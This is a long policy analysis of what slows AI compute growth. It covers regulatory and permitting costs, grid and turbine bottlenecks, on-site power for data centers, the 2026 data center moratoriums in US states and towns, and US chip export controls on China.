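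Liu and colleagues credit China's nuclear record to stable rules, cheap state loans, steady demand and a domestic supply chain. Some Chinese-made parts, such as pumps and cranes, cost half as much as imported ones. In South Korea a single utility designs, builds and runs every plant. French costs rose mainly when the country moved to larger and more complex designs. All of these countries regulate nuclear safety, but they differ in so many other ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of regulation.

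### How much regulation added

American nuclear regulators issued new rules quickly in the 1970s, and their guides on acceptable plant design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Many of the changes applied to plants already under construction, so builders tore out finished work and redesigned the systems around it. The Institute for Progress cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% rise in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation.

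Later studies tried to separate regulation from other causes. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) broke the cost of one standard American design into 61 parts. Indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, caused 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Regulation was one reason for the extra engineering and supervision, along with poor scheduling and low morale.

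They then looked more closely at the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Between 1976 and 2017, interference from safety inspections and similar checks caused about 30% of the rise in its direct cost. Design changes caused about another 30%, and declining performance on site caused most of the rest. Some design changes also responded to safety rules, so regulation's share was probably higher than 30%. The building's direct cost was only 3–4% of the cost of a plant, so its cost history may not represent that of the whole plant.

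*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) examines why a typical American plant finished in 1987 took 98 months when a well-run one took 72. Its model divides the 26 extra months and the $1.31 billion of extra cost among the parties to the project.

| Party responsible | Share of extra cost | Extra months |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management | 40.6% | 7.2 |
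| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 3.4 |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 10.4 |

Late equipment delayed the typical plant about three times as much as the regulator did. But the model depends heavily on its assumptions, including that the regulator caused all the rework from unfinished designs. The typical and well-run plants were both American and finished in the same year, so the calculation leaves out any regulatory delay they shared.

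The 176% estimate covers the years when rules multiplied fastest, while Forsyth and colleagues' 13% share of the delay covers differences between plants under the same rules. Regulation therefore seems to have been a major cause of rising costs, but equipment and management explain much of why some plants did worse than others. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took six years to build, even though the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which led to many new requirements, happened during its construction.

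### Environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it, fund it or give it land. The most thorough study, an environmental impact statement, accounts for about 1% of reviews, according to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025). Impact statements finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years, 28% less than in 2020, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025).

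The official figures understate the wait because they count only the time after an agency publishes notice that it will prepare a statement. Alex Herrgott, a former federal permitting official, calls this a "starting block loophole" in E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*, because agencies could do months of studies before that notice. The figures also leave out projects whose developers gave up.

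Review times for energy projects vary widely. In a sample described in Resources for the Future's *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*, about 60% of projects finished the formal review within two years, but half of the wind projects and a third of the solar projects took longer. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends regulation, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. Better data on the lighter reviews may help settle the question, and Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) uses a new database of 120,000 NEPA documents that covers every level of review.

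In June 2023, Congress set a two-year limit for environmental impact statements. The shorter times in 2024 are weak evidence that the limit worked. A statement finished in mid-2024 after 2.2 years began in the spring of 2022, more than a year before the law passed, so the limit could have shortened only the last part of the process.

Most data centers on private land need no federal impact statement, so faster statements help them mainly by speeding up the power plants, pipelines and transmission lines that supply them. A new transmission line takes an average of ten years to build, according to the Institute for Progress, which supports faster construction. That is several times as long as a typical impact statement takes, although one line may need many other approvals.

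### Waiting for the grid

New sites in Northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for electricity, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Part of the wait is for new power plants, which have their own interconnection queue.

In July 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told grid operators to study proposed power plants in groups and prioritize the readiest projects. The experience of PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states including Virginia, suggests that faster studies are not enough to get plants built. About 57 gigawatts of projects there have finished their studies and received offers or signed agreements to connect. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 gigawatts of projects that already had full agreements, according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026),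 which attributes this to permit denials, late equipment and financing problems.

Permitting accounted for 29% of the changes to PJM project schedules between January 2023 and January 2026, against 23% for the supply chain. These percentages measure how often each cause changed a schedule, not how many months it added, so one long wait for a turbine could add more time than several short permit delays.

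Waits for gas turbines and the transformers that connect a power plant to the grid have grown from about 18 months to three or four years. As a result, a gas plant that once took about two years to develop now takes at least four. The shortage has added about as much time as a typical environmental impact statement takes. Demand explains much of the shortage. American electricity use barely grew for decades, so manufacturers had little reason to expand until data centers began ordering equipment.

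Texas has long connected new power plants faster than most of the country. Its grid operator, ERCOT, requires mainly local upgrades before a plant starts up, then cuts the plant's output when power lines are full. Elsewhere, developers usually wait for a study of the wider network and help pay for upgrading it. But Texas also has cheap gas, easier air permits for on-site power and a single state agency that approves pipelines within its borders. Comparing Texas with PJM would therefore attribute the effects of these other advantages to the connection rules.

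### Federal measures since 2025

In January 2025 President Biden told agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers that ran on clean energy. The Institute for Progress objected that this did too little to speed up permits or relieve the turbine shortage. It proposed "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, in which companies would get faster approvals and accept stricter security.

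President Trump replaced Biden's order in July 2025 with Executive Order 14318. It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power plants, transmission lines and equipment that serve them. Trump told agencies to exempt more of this work from environmental review and to presume that a project doesn't need review if federal funding covers less than half its cost. He also told them to revise air and water rules and make federal and military land available. The Energy Department picked four of its own sites for such projects, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

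Several major agencies had rewritten their NEPA procedures by then, according to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026). FERC then ordered PJM in December 2025 to write clear rules for data centers built beside power plants. At the Energy Department's direction, FERC also opened a rulemaking on faster connections for sites that draw more than 20 megawatts. In June 2026 it approved a faster track for new power plants in PJM, with studies that take about ten months.

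Herrgott says that a project saved eight months because two agencies studied its effects on salmon at the same time. This is one supporter's estimate for one project. It comes from an article about fossil energy that describes the wider results as mixed.

The growth in American data centers in 2026 is weak evidence of whether Trump's order worked. If a project received its final approvals the day Trump signed the order and then took the 24 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated for construction, it would open in July 2027, so most of the sites that opened in 2026 must have had approvals before the order. Once later sites open, researchers could compare projects just above and below the 100-megawatt threshold, although developers may have enlarged their plans to qualify.

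Texas has also changed its rules for large users of power. Since July 2026, a 1,000-megawatt data center that builds its own power plant can connect if it agrees never to draw more than, say, 100 megawatts from the grid. A site without a power plant can connect at full size if it lets ERCOT reduce its demand when lines are congested. The first option lets a site run more of its computers while it waits for new power lines, but ERCOT says it does not make the connection itself faster.

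### Building a power plant on site

Behind-the-meter plants for data centers mostly use gas turbines, engines or fuel cells. Many developers plan to connect to the grid later and keep the generators as backup.

Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, about 20 gigawatts of them placed in the second quarter of 2026. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells this data to the industry. They expect on-site plants to power only about 3 gigawatts of computing equipment in the United States by the end of 2026.

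The 75 gigawatts of generators will also power less than 75 gigawatts of computing equipment, because a site without a grid connection needs spare generators. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has more than 2.1 gigawatts of engines for 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment, and Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico is planned to have 2.45 gigawatts for 1.3 gigawatts. At those ratios, 75 gigawatts of generators would power 40 to 50 gigawatts of computing equipment.

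Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an on-site power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. If the rest of the data center costs $30 billion per gigawatt, the plant is about 14% of the total. If newer chips raise the rest to $50 billion, the plant's share falls to 9%. The extra cost of building on site is smaller than these shares because a company on the grid also pays for power plants through its electricity bills, but on-site plants usually use fuel less efficiently.

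Avoiding a delay can justify the cost of building a power plant. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model implies that a one-year delay costs about $5.4 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a $5 billion power plant pays for itself if it lets the data center open 11 months sooner. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that an AI company could earn back the cost in about 20 days, but they assume revenue of $100 billion a year per gigawatt, which few companies could achieve across all their computers.

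Developers still need air permits, mostly from states. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides usually faces a longer federal review, and the threshold is much lower in polluted areas. With good emission controls, a gas plant reaches 250 tons a year at roughly 260 megawatts. Gigawatt campuses therefore have to go through the longer review, run their generators less or buy cleaner ones.

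Permitting times can differ greatly between states. In Texas, the developer of a proposed 560-megawatt fuel cell plant paid a $900 fee and received a permit in 26 days. In New Mexico, the developer of Project Jupiter applied in November 2025 to run two gas plants, each with an emissions limit just under the 250-ton threshold. State officials said limits so close to the threshold were not practically enforceable, and members of the public submitted more than 7,000 comments. In April 2026 the developer switched to fuel cells, which it expected to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 92%. The state's Supreme Court paused the permit proceedings in August. The pipeline meant to supply the site also missed its August start date, so a quicker permit would not have been enough to start generating power then.

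Rules can also lead a company to build a data center's power plant in a different state from the data center. xAI put its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and the power plant just across the state line in Mississippi. Mississippi officials let the plant's turbines run for up to 12 months as temporary equipment without an air permit, then approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant in March 2026. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court.

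### Whether power limits American AI

The best argument that power supply limits American AI development starts with a projected gap between electricity supply and demand. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data center construction to rise from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 gigawatts in 2030. They expect the grid to gain only about 15 gigawatts of reliable capacity a year, rising to 20 or more by 2030, and other customers need some of it. They estimate that the grid's spare capacity will run out by 2027.

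On-site power cannot easily close that gap, because it relies on many of the same suppliers and workers. Major turbine makers have few open delivery slots before 2030. A plant with its own engines still needs transformers, switchgear and electricians, as does the data center. SemiAnalysis estimates that the United States will be short 288,000 data center construction workers in 2027. A company can pay to move up the line, but another company then waits longer until manufacturers expand and workers finish training.

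Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues, to the contrary, that American power supply stayed flat for decades because demand did, and that AI companies can now afford more. Chips cost about ten times as much as power in a leading data center, so power would still be much cheaper than chips even if its price tripled. Epoch AI's researchers expect power shortages to delay construction by months, not years.

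One estimate, presented as aggressive, puts demand at 100 gigawatts by 2030. Two of the largest turbine makers alone plan to produce more than 200 gigawatts of turbines by then. Solar installations could add about 40 gigawatts of reliable supply. The biggest source could be flexible power use, because the grid has spare capacity except at peak times. One study estimates that data centers could use 76 gigawatts of existing capacity if they cut their annual power use by just 0.25%, mostly during peaks.

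Some of these numbers are on the high side. The turbines are for customers worldwide, and Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has tested flexible demand at anywhere near 100 gigawatts. The turbine shortage has worsened since the article appeared in December 2025, but buyers have found other equipment, as Epoch AI predicted. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier, and one engine maker plans to raise output from 3.5 to about 10 gigawatts a year by 2030.

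According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power capacity of the largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and AI hardware gets about 40% more computing from the same power each year. Together, these trends imply that compute at the largest site grows about 3.2-fold a year. That is somewhat slower than the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI estimated in 2024, but the comparison does not show that power caused the difference. Companies can also train across several sites.

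TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) describes local power shortages rather than a nationwide one. Goldman Sachs expects little tightening in Texas and Georgia, where large power plants are on the way, but limited room for data centers in Tennessee, New England and Florida. Developers can avoid some constraints by building elsewhere in the country, so a state that fixes its own delays may mostly win projects from other states.

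At the end of 2026, sites with power are probably still scarcer than chips nationally. Microsoft's spending cut, which followed late delivery of data center capacity, is consistent with this. A developer starting work now is limited mostly by equipment and skilled labor, and permits matter more in some states than in others. By the time a new site opens, chips may have become the limit, as SemiAnalysis expects for 2027 or 2028.

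The cost of building on-site power gives a rough measure of how much better grid policy could speed up AI. If a frontier company with a fixed budget spends 14% of it on power plants that a better grid would have made unnecessary, it buys about 14% less compute. By the rule of thumb, that delays progress by about 1.3 months if compute doubles every six months, or 2.7 months if it doubles every year. Prompt grid connections for every site would recover at most that much time by cutting costs, plus any delay that companies cannot now pay to avoid. For example, if a lack of power makes every new site open three months late, fixing the problem would bring progress forward by up to another three months.

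## Project counts after data center moratoriums and grid freezes

Officials who control permits and grid connections can also use them to slow construction. In 2026, American states, counties and towns imposed hundreds of data center moratoriums, which temporarily halt new approvals or construction. Several research firms have counted the projects at risk, and their headline figures range from 6% of coming capacity to more than half, mostly because they divide by different totals.

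### The halts of 2026

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a data center moratorium in July 2026 that should last until July 2027 unless the state ends it early. By then, 14 states had proposed similar bans, and Maine's had failed by a single vote, according to Zafar's *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide* (2026). Maine's bill, which the governor vetoed in April, would have been the first statewide ban, but developers were planning less than 5 megawatts of capacity in the whole state, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

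Texas has almost a quarter of the country's planned capacity, so a freeze there matters far more. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals of new data center connections until state regulators and the grid operator, ERCOT, had audited the projects in the queue (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Developers had to disclose their tax breaks, power and water use, and owners, and Abbott wanted ERCOT to refuse any project that failed the audit. The queue held more than 1,800 projects, with requests totaling 474 gigawatts, over five times the Texas grid's record demand. Eleven days later, officials planned to audit at most 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*).

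On September 21, Texas also froze environmental permits for data centers, including permits for on-site power plants, so developers could no longer avoid the grid freeze by generating their own electricity. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, and by November 17, eight weeks after the permit freeze began, regulators had resumed reviewing permits (Foxhall 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*).

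The hold on grid connections depends on the audit. ERCOT said in August that it aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*), and it later set a target of December 10. Filing the audit does not by itself reopen approvals. Hinojosa, who takes office in January, campaigned on a moratorium on all data center approvals until the state passes new laws. Those laws will require a deal because Republicans still control the state Senate (Thomas, 2026, *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*).

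Other halts are more limited. Oregon stopped making state land available for data centers, then in October extended the freeze to air and water permits until July 1, 2027. Counties and towns have passed more than 300 bans. In September the board of Loudoun County, in the heart of Virginia's data center market, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD, a data center trade publication.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on AI data centers. NYU Stern's *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* judged it unlikely to pass, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers, but President Trump could veto it.

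### Why most bans delayed nothing

SemiAnalysis individually checked the projects in areas with local moratoriums. In September, it counted about 20 gigawatts in those areas and estimated that the bans would delay 1.5 gigawatts. By October, the total was 21 gigawatts, with 2.3 gigawatts likely to be delayed, all in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most of the bans did not cover a project's site, did not apply to its permit or did not affect its timeline.

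A ban doesn't stop any projects if nobody is about to build in the area it covers. At least four Indiana counties had passed moratoriums by April, and none of them had any data centers. A ban also doesn't stop a project that already has the approval in question or never needed it. For example, a county that stops rezoning farmland does not affect a campus on land that it rezoned last year. Nor does a ban delay a project if it expires before the developer needs the approval. A pause that ends in July 2027 would not delay a campus that needs an air permit late that year.

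The October estimate excluded the Texas permit freeze. Two weeks later, SemiAnalysis called a prolonged freeze there the biggest risk to its forecast, in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). Counting existing projects also misses any that developers decided not to propose because of a ban. Few outsiders can check which three projects SemiAnalysis expects to be late.

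Local opposition can delay a project without a formal ban. Oracle told investors in June that Project Jupiter in New Mexico would reach customers in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect that to happen in 2029. The state land office refused to let the site's gas pipeline cross state land, federal regulators then demanded a full review of other routes, and the pipeline company said none were workable. Delaying the site's 1.3 gigawatts by two years would lose 2.6 gigawatt-years of computing. The 2.3 gigawatts held up by local bans would have to be delayed by more than a year to lose as much.

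### The claim that half of 2026's capacity would slip

In February the data firm Sightline Climate reported that as many as half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could face delays, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Up to 11 gigawatts of that capacity had been announced but showed no sign of construction, and a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. On April 1 Bloomberg published Sightline's US figures, which showed that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due in 2026 were under construction. Within days, other outlets claimed that half of the country's new data centers had been delayed or canceled.

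Knuhtsen and colleagues used satellite images to argue that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. They also argued that many announced projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus, with 300 megawatts to open that year, but satellite images show no work on the site. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, planned to open 50 megawatts of a 1.2-gigawatt campus in 2026, but some public trackers listed all 1.2 gigawatts as due that year.

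In six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for those that developers rent out. The satellite images are better evidence, because a forecast can be stable and still be wrong. The two firms sell competing data, and the final figures for 2026 will show which firm was closer.

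Knuhtsen and colleagues agree that real projects also fall behind schedule, often for reasons unrelated to policy. The developer of a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius promised the first 50 megawatts in four months, but delivering them took 10 or 11 because suppliers were late and the cooling equipment took longer to install than expected.

### Dividing by different totals

The table compares the main counts. All of them cover the United States.

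| Count | Gigawatts at risk | Total it is measured against | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, October: likely delays from local bans | 2.3 | 38 due in 2027 | 6% |
| The same delays | 2.3 | 21 in areas with local bans | 11% |
| Cleanview, November: states whose governor backs a pause | 158.6 | About 387 planned, for any date | 41% |
| SemiAnalysis, November: states where a candidate for governor backed a pause | About 30 | 62.2 due in 2028 | 48% |
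| Sightline, April: not yet under construction | About 7 | 12 announced for 2026 | 58% |

The 41% figure comes from Thomas, whose firm, Cleanview, tracks energy and data center projects. It is a share of a total more than six times what SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2028, so many of these projects will open much later or never. Thomas expects the new governors to pause construction and write new rules rather than ban data centers, and thinks the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction are less at risk.

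Many proposed projects would never have been built, so a pause has no effect on them. In April, large power users had requests for more than 410 gigawatts in the Texas queue, and SemiAnalysis considered 311 gigawatts of that to be phantom demand from data centers. A 2025 state law made developers prove that they controlled a site and pay at least $100,000 for a grid study, and speculative filings began to slow. The queue still grew to 474 gigawatts by August.

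Small totals can also understate a moratorium's long-term effect. SemiAnalysis leaves most early-stage projects out of its near-term forecasts, which makes sense for predicting what opens in 2026 or 2027. But a moratorium mostly affects projects that have not yet been approved, and Knuhtsen and colleagues note that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. A long halt that began in 2026 could therefore remove a lot of capacity from 2029 and 2030 while barely changing the count for 2027.

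SemiAnalysis's forecasts for 2027 also differ mainly in what they cover. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast more than 50 gigawatts worldwide. The 38 gigawatts in the October audit is apparently the American part of that, and the firm's November figure of 33.8 gigawatts covers only the 20 leading states. The investor Brad Gerstner, who doubted the worldwide forecast, quoted it as 43 gigawatts, which may have been an earlier version.

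### From gigawatts to weeks

Losing 2.3 of the 38 gigawatts due in 2027 would be a 6% cut. With compute doubling every six months, the rule of thumb for lost compute gives a delay of about 16 days.

That overstates the effect because the formula uses the share of all compute lost, not the share of one year's additions. Companies will still have the data centers they built before 2027. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, the 50 gigawatts due in 2027 roughly equals everything the world had built through 2024. Even without counting what was added in 2025 and 2026, the world would then have at least 100 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and losing 2.3 of them would delay progress by about six days. That estimate is probably too low, because many older data centers don't run AI and newer ones hold much better chips. However, the three projects are late rather than canceled, which would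 reduce the effect.

The delay could be longer for a single company. If one developer planned to have 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and all three delayed projects were meant for it, it would lose 23% of its compute, which would set it back a little over two months. It could shorten the delay by renting capacity elsewhere. The frontier as a whole would slow by that much only if no competitor was close behind.

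A harsher halt would still have a limited effect on 2027. About three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in the 20 leading states was already under construction by November, leaving about 8.5 gigawatts that officials could stop. Losing all of it would delay progress by about two months, an estimate that doesn't account for existing compute.

Construction has not started on most of the capacity due in 2028. Texas accounts for close to 30% of it, or roughly 18 gigawatts. Before the election, Barkin and colleagues calculated that the permit freeze would last eight months if it ended with the legislature's regular session in May, and close to a year if it continued until new laws took effect. Permitting has since resumed, but Hinojosa could stop it again.

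If a new Texas freeze made every data center due there in 2028 open six months late, and openings were spread evenly over the year, half of the 18 gigawatts due in the state that year would slip into 2029. That is about 9% of the 100 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2027 and 2028 together, enough for a delay of a little under a month at the end of 2028. The estimate is high because some Texas projects already have their approvals, and developers could move others to different states.

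A federal moratorium could have a much larger effect than a state one, because developers could not avoid it by building in another state. If it let current construction finish but stopped all 62 gigawatts due in 2028, the country would lose 62% of its additions over the two years. The formula gives a delay of about eight months by the end of 2028. This is an upper limit, since it ignores older data centers, foreign ones and the part of the 2028 capacity that is already under construction.

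### Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin

American moratoriums are too new to show where the investment goes. Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin restricted data centers several years ago, long enough ago to see what developers did next.

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much of its limited land and electricity. Many developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021, and within three years companies had built or planned more than a gigawatt there. Cheaper land and power and rising demand for AI would probably have led to growth in Johor anyway, though more slowly. Singapore ended the pause in January 2022 but made developers compete for new capacity. In 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants that had to meet strict efficiency standards, and in 2024 it promised at least 300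 megawatts more.

In July 2019, Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer halted new data centers for a year. When the halt ended, they confined new sites to certain areas and limited the industry's growth. In 2022 the national government restricted the largest data centers to two places in the north of the country. Frankfurt's data center market, which had been smaller than Amsterdam's, overtook it during these years. Some of that growth may have come from Amsterdam, but Frankfurt is also a banking center with one of the world's busiest internet exchanges. In 2025 Amsterdam decided to allow no new data centers until at least 2030, largely because its grid was full.

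Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, said in early 2022 that it did not expect to connect new data centers in Dublin before 2028, though those that already had contracts could still expand. Data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Growth continued despite the years-long freeze on new contracts, much as SemiAnalysis expects for American projects in 2027. In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator adopted a new policy that lets data centers connect if they provide generators or batteries that can meet their full demand.

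All three places replaced their halts with conditions, and the same may happen in the United States. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that moratoriums work only if officials use the time to gather data and work with companies and residents. Barkin and colleagues found that 11 of 20 leading nominees for governor wanted conditions instead of a pause. They worry less about conditions, such as paying for grid upgrades or studying water use, because developers can meet them and keep building.

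Johor could absorb much of Singapore's demand because the amounts were small by today's standards. SemiAnalysis's forecasts imply that countries outside the United States will add about 12 gigawatts in 2027. They would have to build more than four times as fast to replace a year of American construction. So a US halt would probably reduce the world total for several years, even if every company tried to move abroad.

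## Measured effects of chip export controls on China

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. This is the main attempt by one government to slow another country's AI development. The controls could affect how much compute Chinese developers use, how many AI chips China makes, or how many months its best models trail American ones. One of these can change without the others, because a developer that is short of chips can still learn from a rival's models.

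### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes US export controls, issued the first broad rules on October 7, 2022. They cut China off from the H100, Nvidia's best AI chip at the time, and made American toolmakers pull their engineers out of China's advanced chip factories. Nvidia responded with the H800, which stayed just inside the limits. A year later the agency tightened the rules to close loopholes like this one, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the agency also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used beside AI processors.

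The rules then loosened. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for AI chips almost everywhere, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April and allowed them again that summer. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused a rule that had extended the controls to affiliates of restricted companies. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved Nvidia's H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The H200 is from the same generation as the H100, one behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the change did not cover.

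In November 2026 the US government tightened the rules again. Until then, a Malaysian company could buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese developer. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary already needed a license to buy them, as guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license whenever the seller knows that a data center anywhere in the world will supply a significant amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

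"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits it handles in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which would be nearly three times the limit.

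The limit covers a single data center or a group of data centers linked to work as one. A Chinese developer could still rent smaller clusters at unconnected sites, which would help with experiments and serving customers but not with one large training run. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for users, so a company might label other work as recommendation. Data centers already over the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license, so any effect would not show yet.

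Congress may tighten the controls further. Three bills on chip exports are due to be added to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for them for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act would require exporters to check in some way whether chips have been diverted. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the version a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to impose this requirement and doesn't demand surprise inspections, though Rehman has no legal training and the final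 text may differ. Beijing has denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### The compute that Chinese developers can use

Chinese developers get compute by buying American chips legally, smuggling them, renting them abroad or using Chinese ones. Legal purchases are the easiest to count. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200-generation products in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026). That was about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct*, 2026). On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume, but it did not explain why.

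By then Beijing was limiting legal sales more than Washington was. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, reportedly for up to 100,000 chips each. But Beijing restricted imports because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, and the first deliveries came only in August. According to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

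Those 600,000 chips would draw roughly 0.8 gigawatts, a little over half of what OpenAI plans to install at its campus in Shackelford County, Texas. They would also do less computation per watt than the newer chips there. Nvidia's quarterly sales of $2.4 billion cannot have included many of them, since that would be only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the usual price.

In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a Council on Foreign Relations collection, Chris McGuire warned that legal chip sales could give China's domestic AI compute a two- to three-year boost in 2026 alone. The episode overturned this forecast, which assumed that China would take the chips.

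Smuggling is harder to measure, but individual cases are large. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers with advanced chips to China, about as much as a quarter of Nvidia's legal sales there. Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington, made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have reached China, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

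Rented compute may matter most for frontier models. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asia. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favor of tighter controls, cites that report as evidence of a loophole. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit if they had less compute.

The same paper cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Without them, the ratio would be lower, and nobody outside the companies involved knows how much smuggled and rented compute to add to China's total.

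When chip factories are running at full capacity, a processor that export controls stop Nvidia from selling in China goes to another buyer, often an American one. The controls can therefore slow Chinese developers without reducing the world's total compute, and they may slightly speed up American developers at the frontier.

### China's own chips

Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, was on course to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis of the two companies' plans that Anthropic cites. At those ratios, Huawei's output would stay level if Nvidia's doubled in 2027. These forecasts leave out other Chinese designers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

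Controls on chipmaking tools explain much of the shortfall. Advanced factories elsewhere print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but China cannot buy EUV machines. Its largest manufacturer, SMIC, instead uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints each layer in several passes, which works but adds a chance of defects with each extra pass. *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, cites a press report that the yield of Huawei's AI chips at SMIC (the share that work) had risen from 20% to 40% in a year. That would double the number of working chips from the same wafers without new machines.

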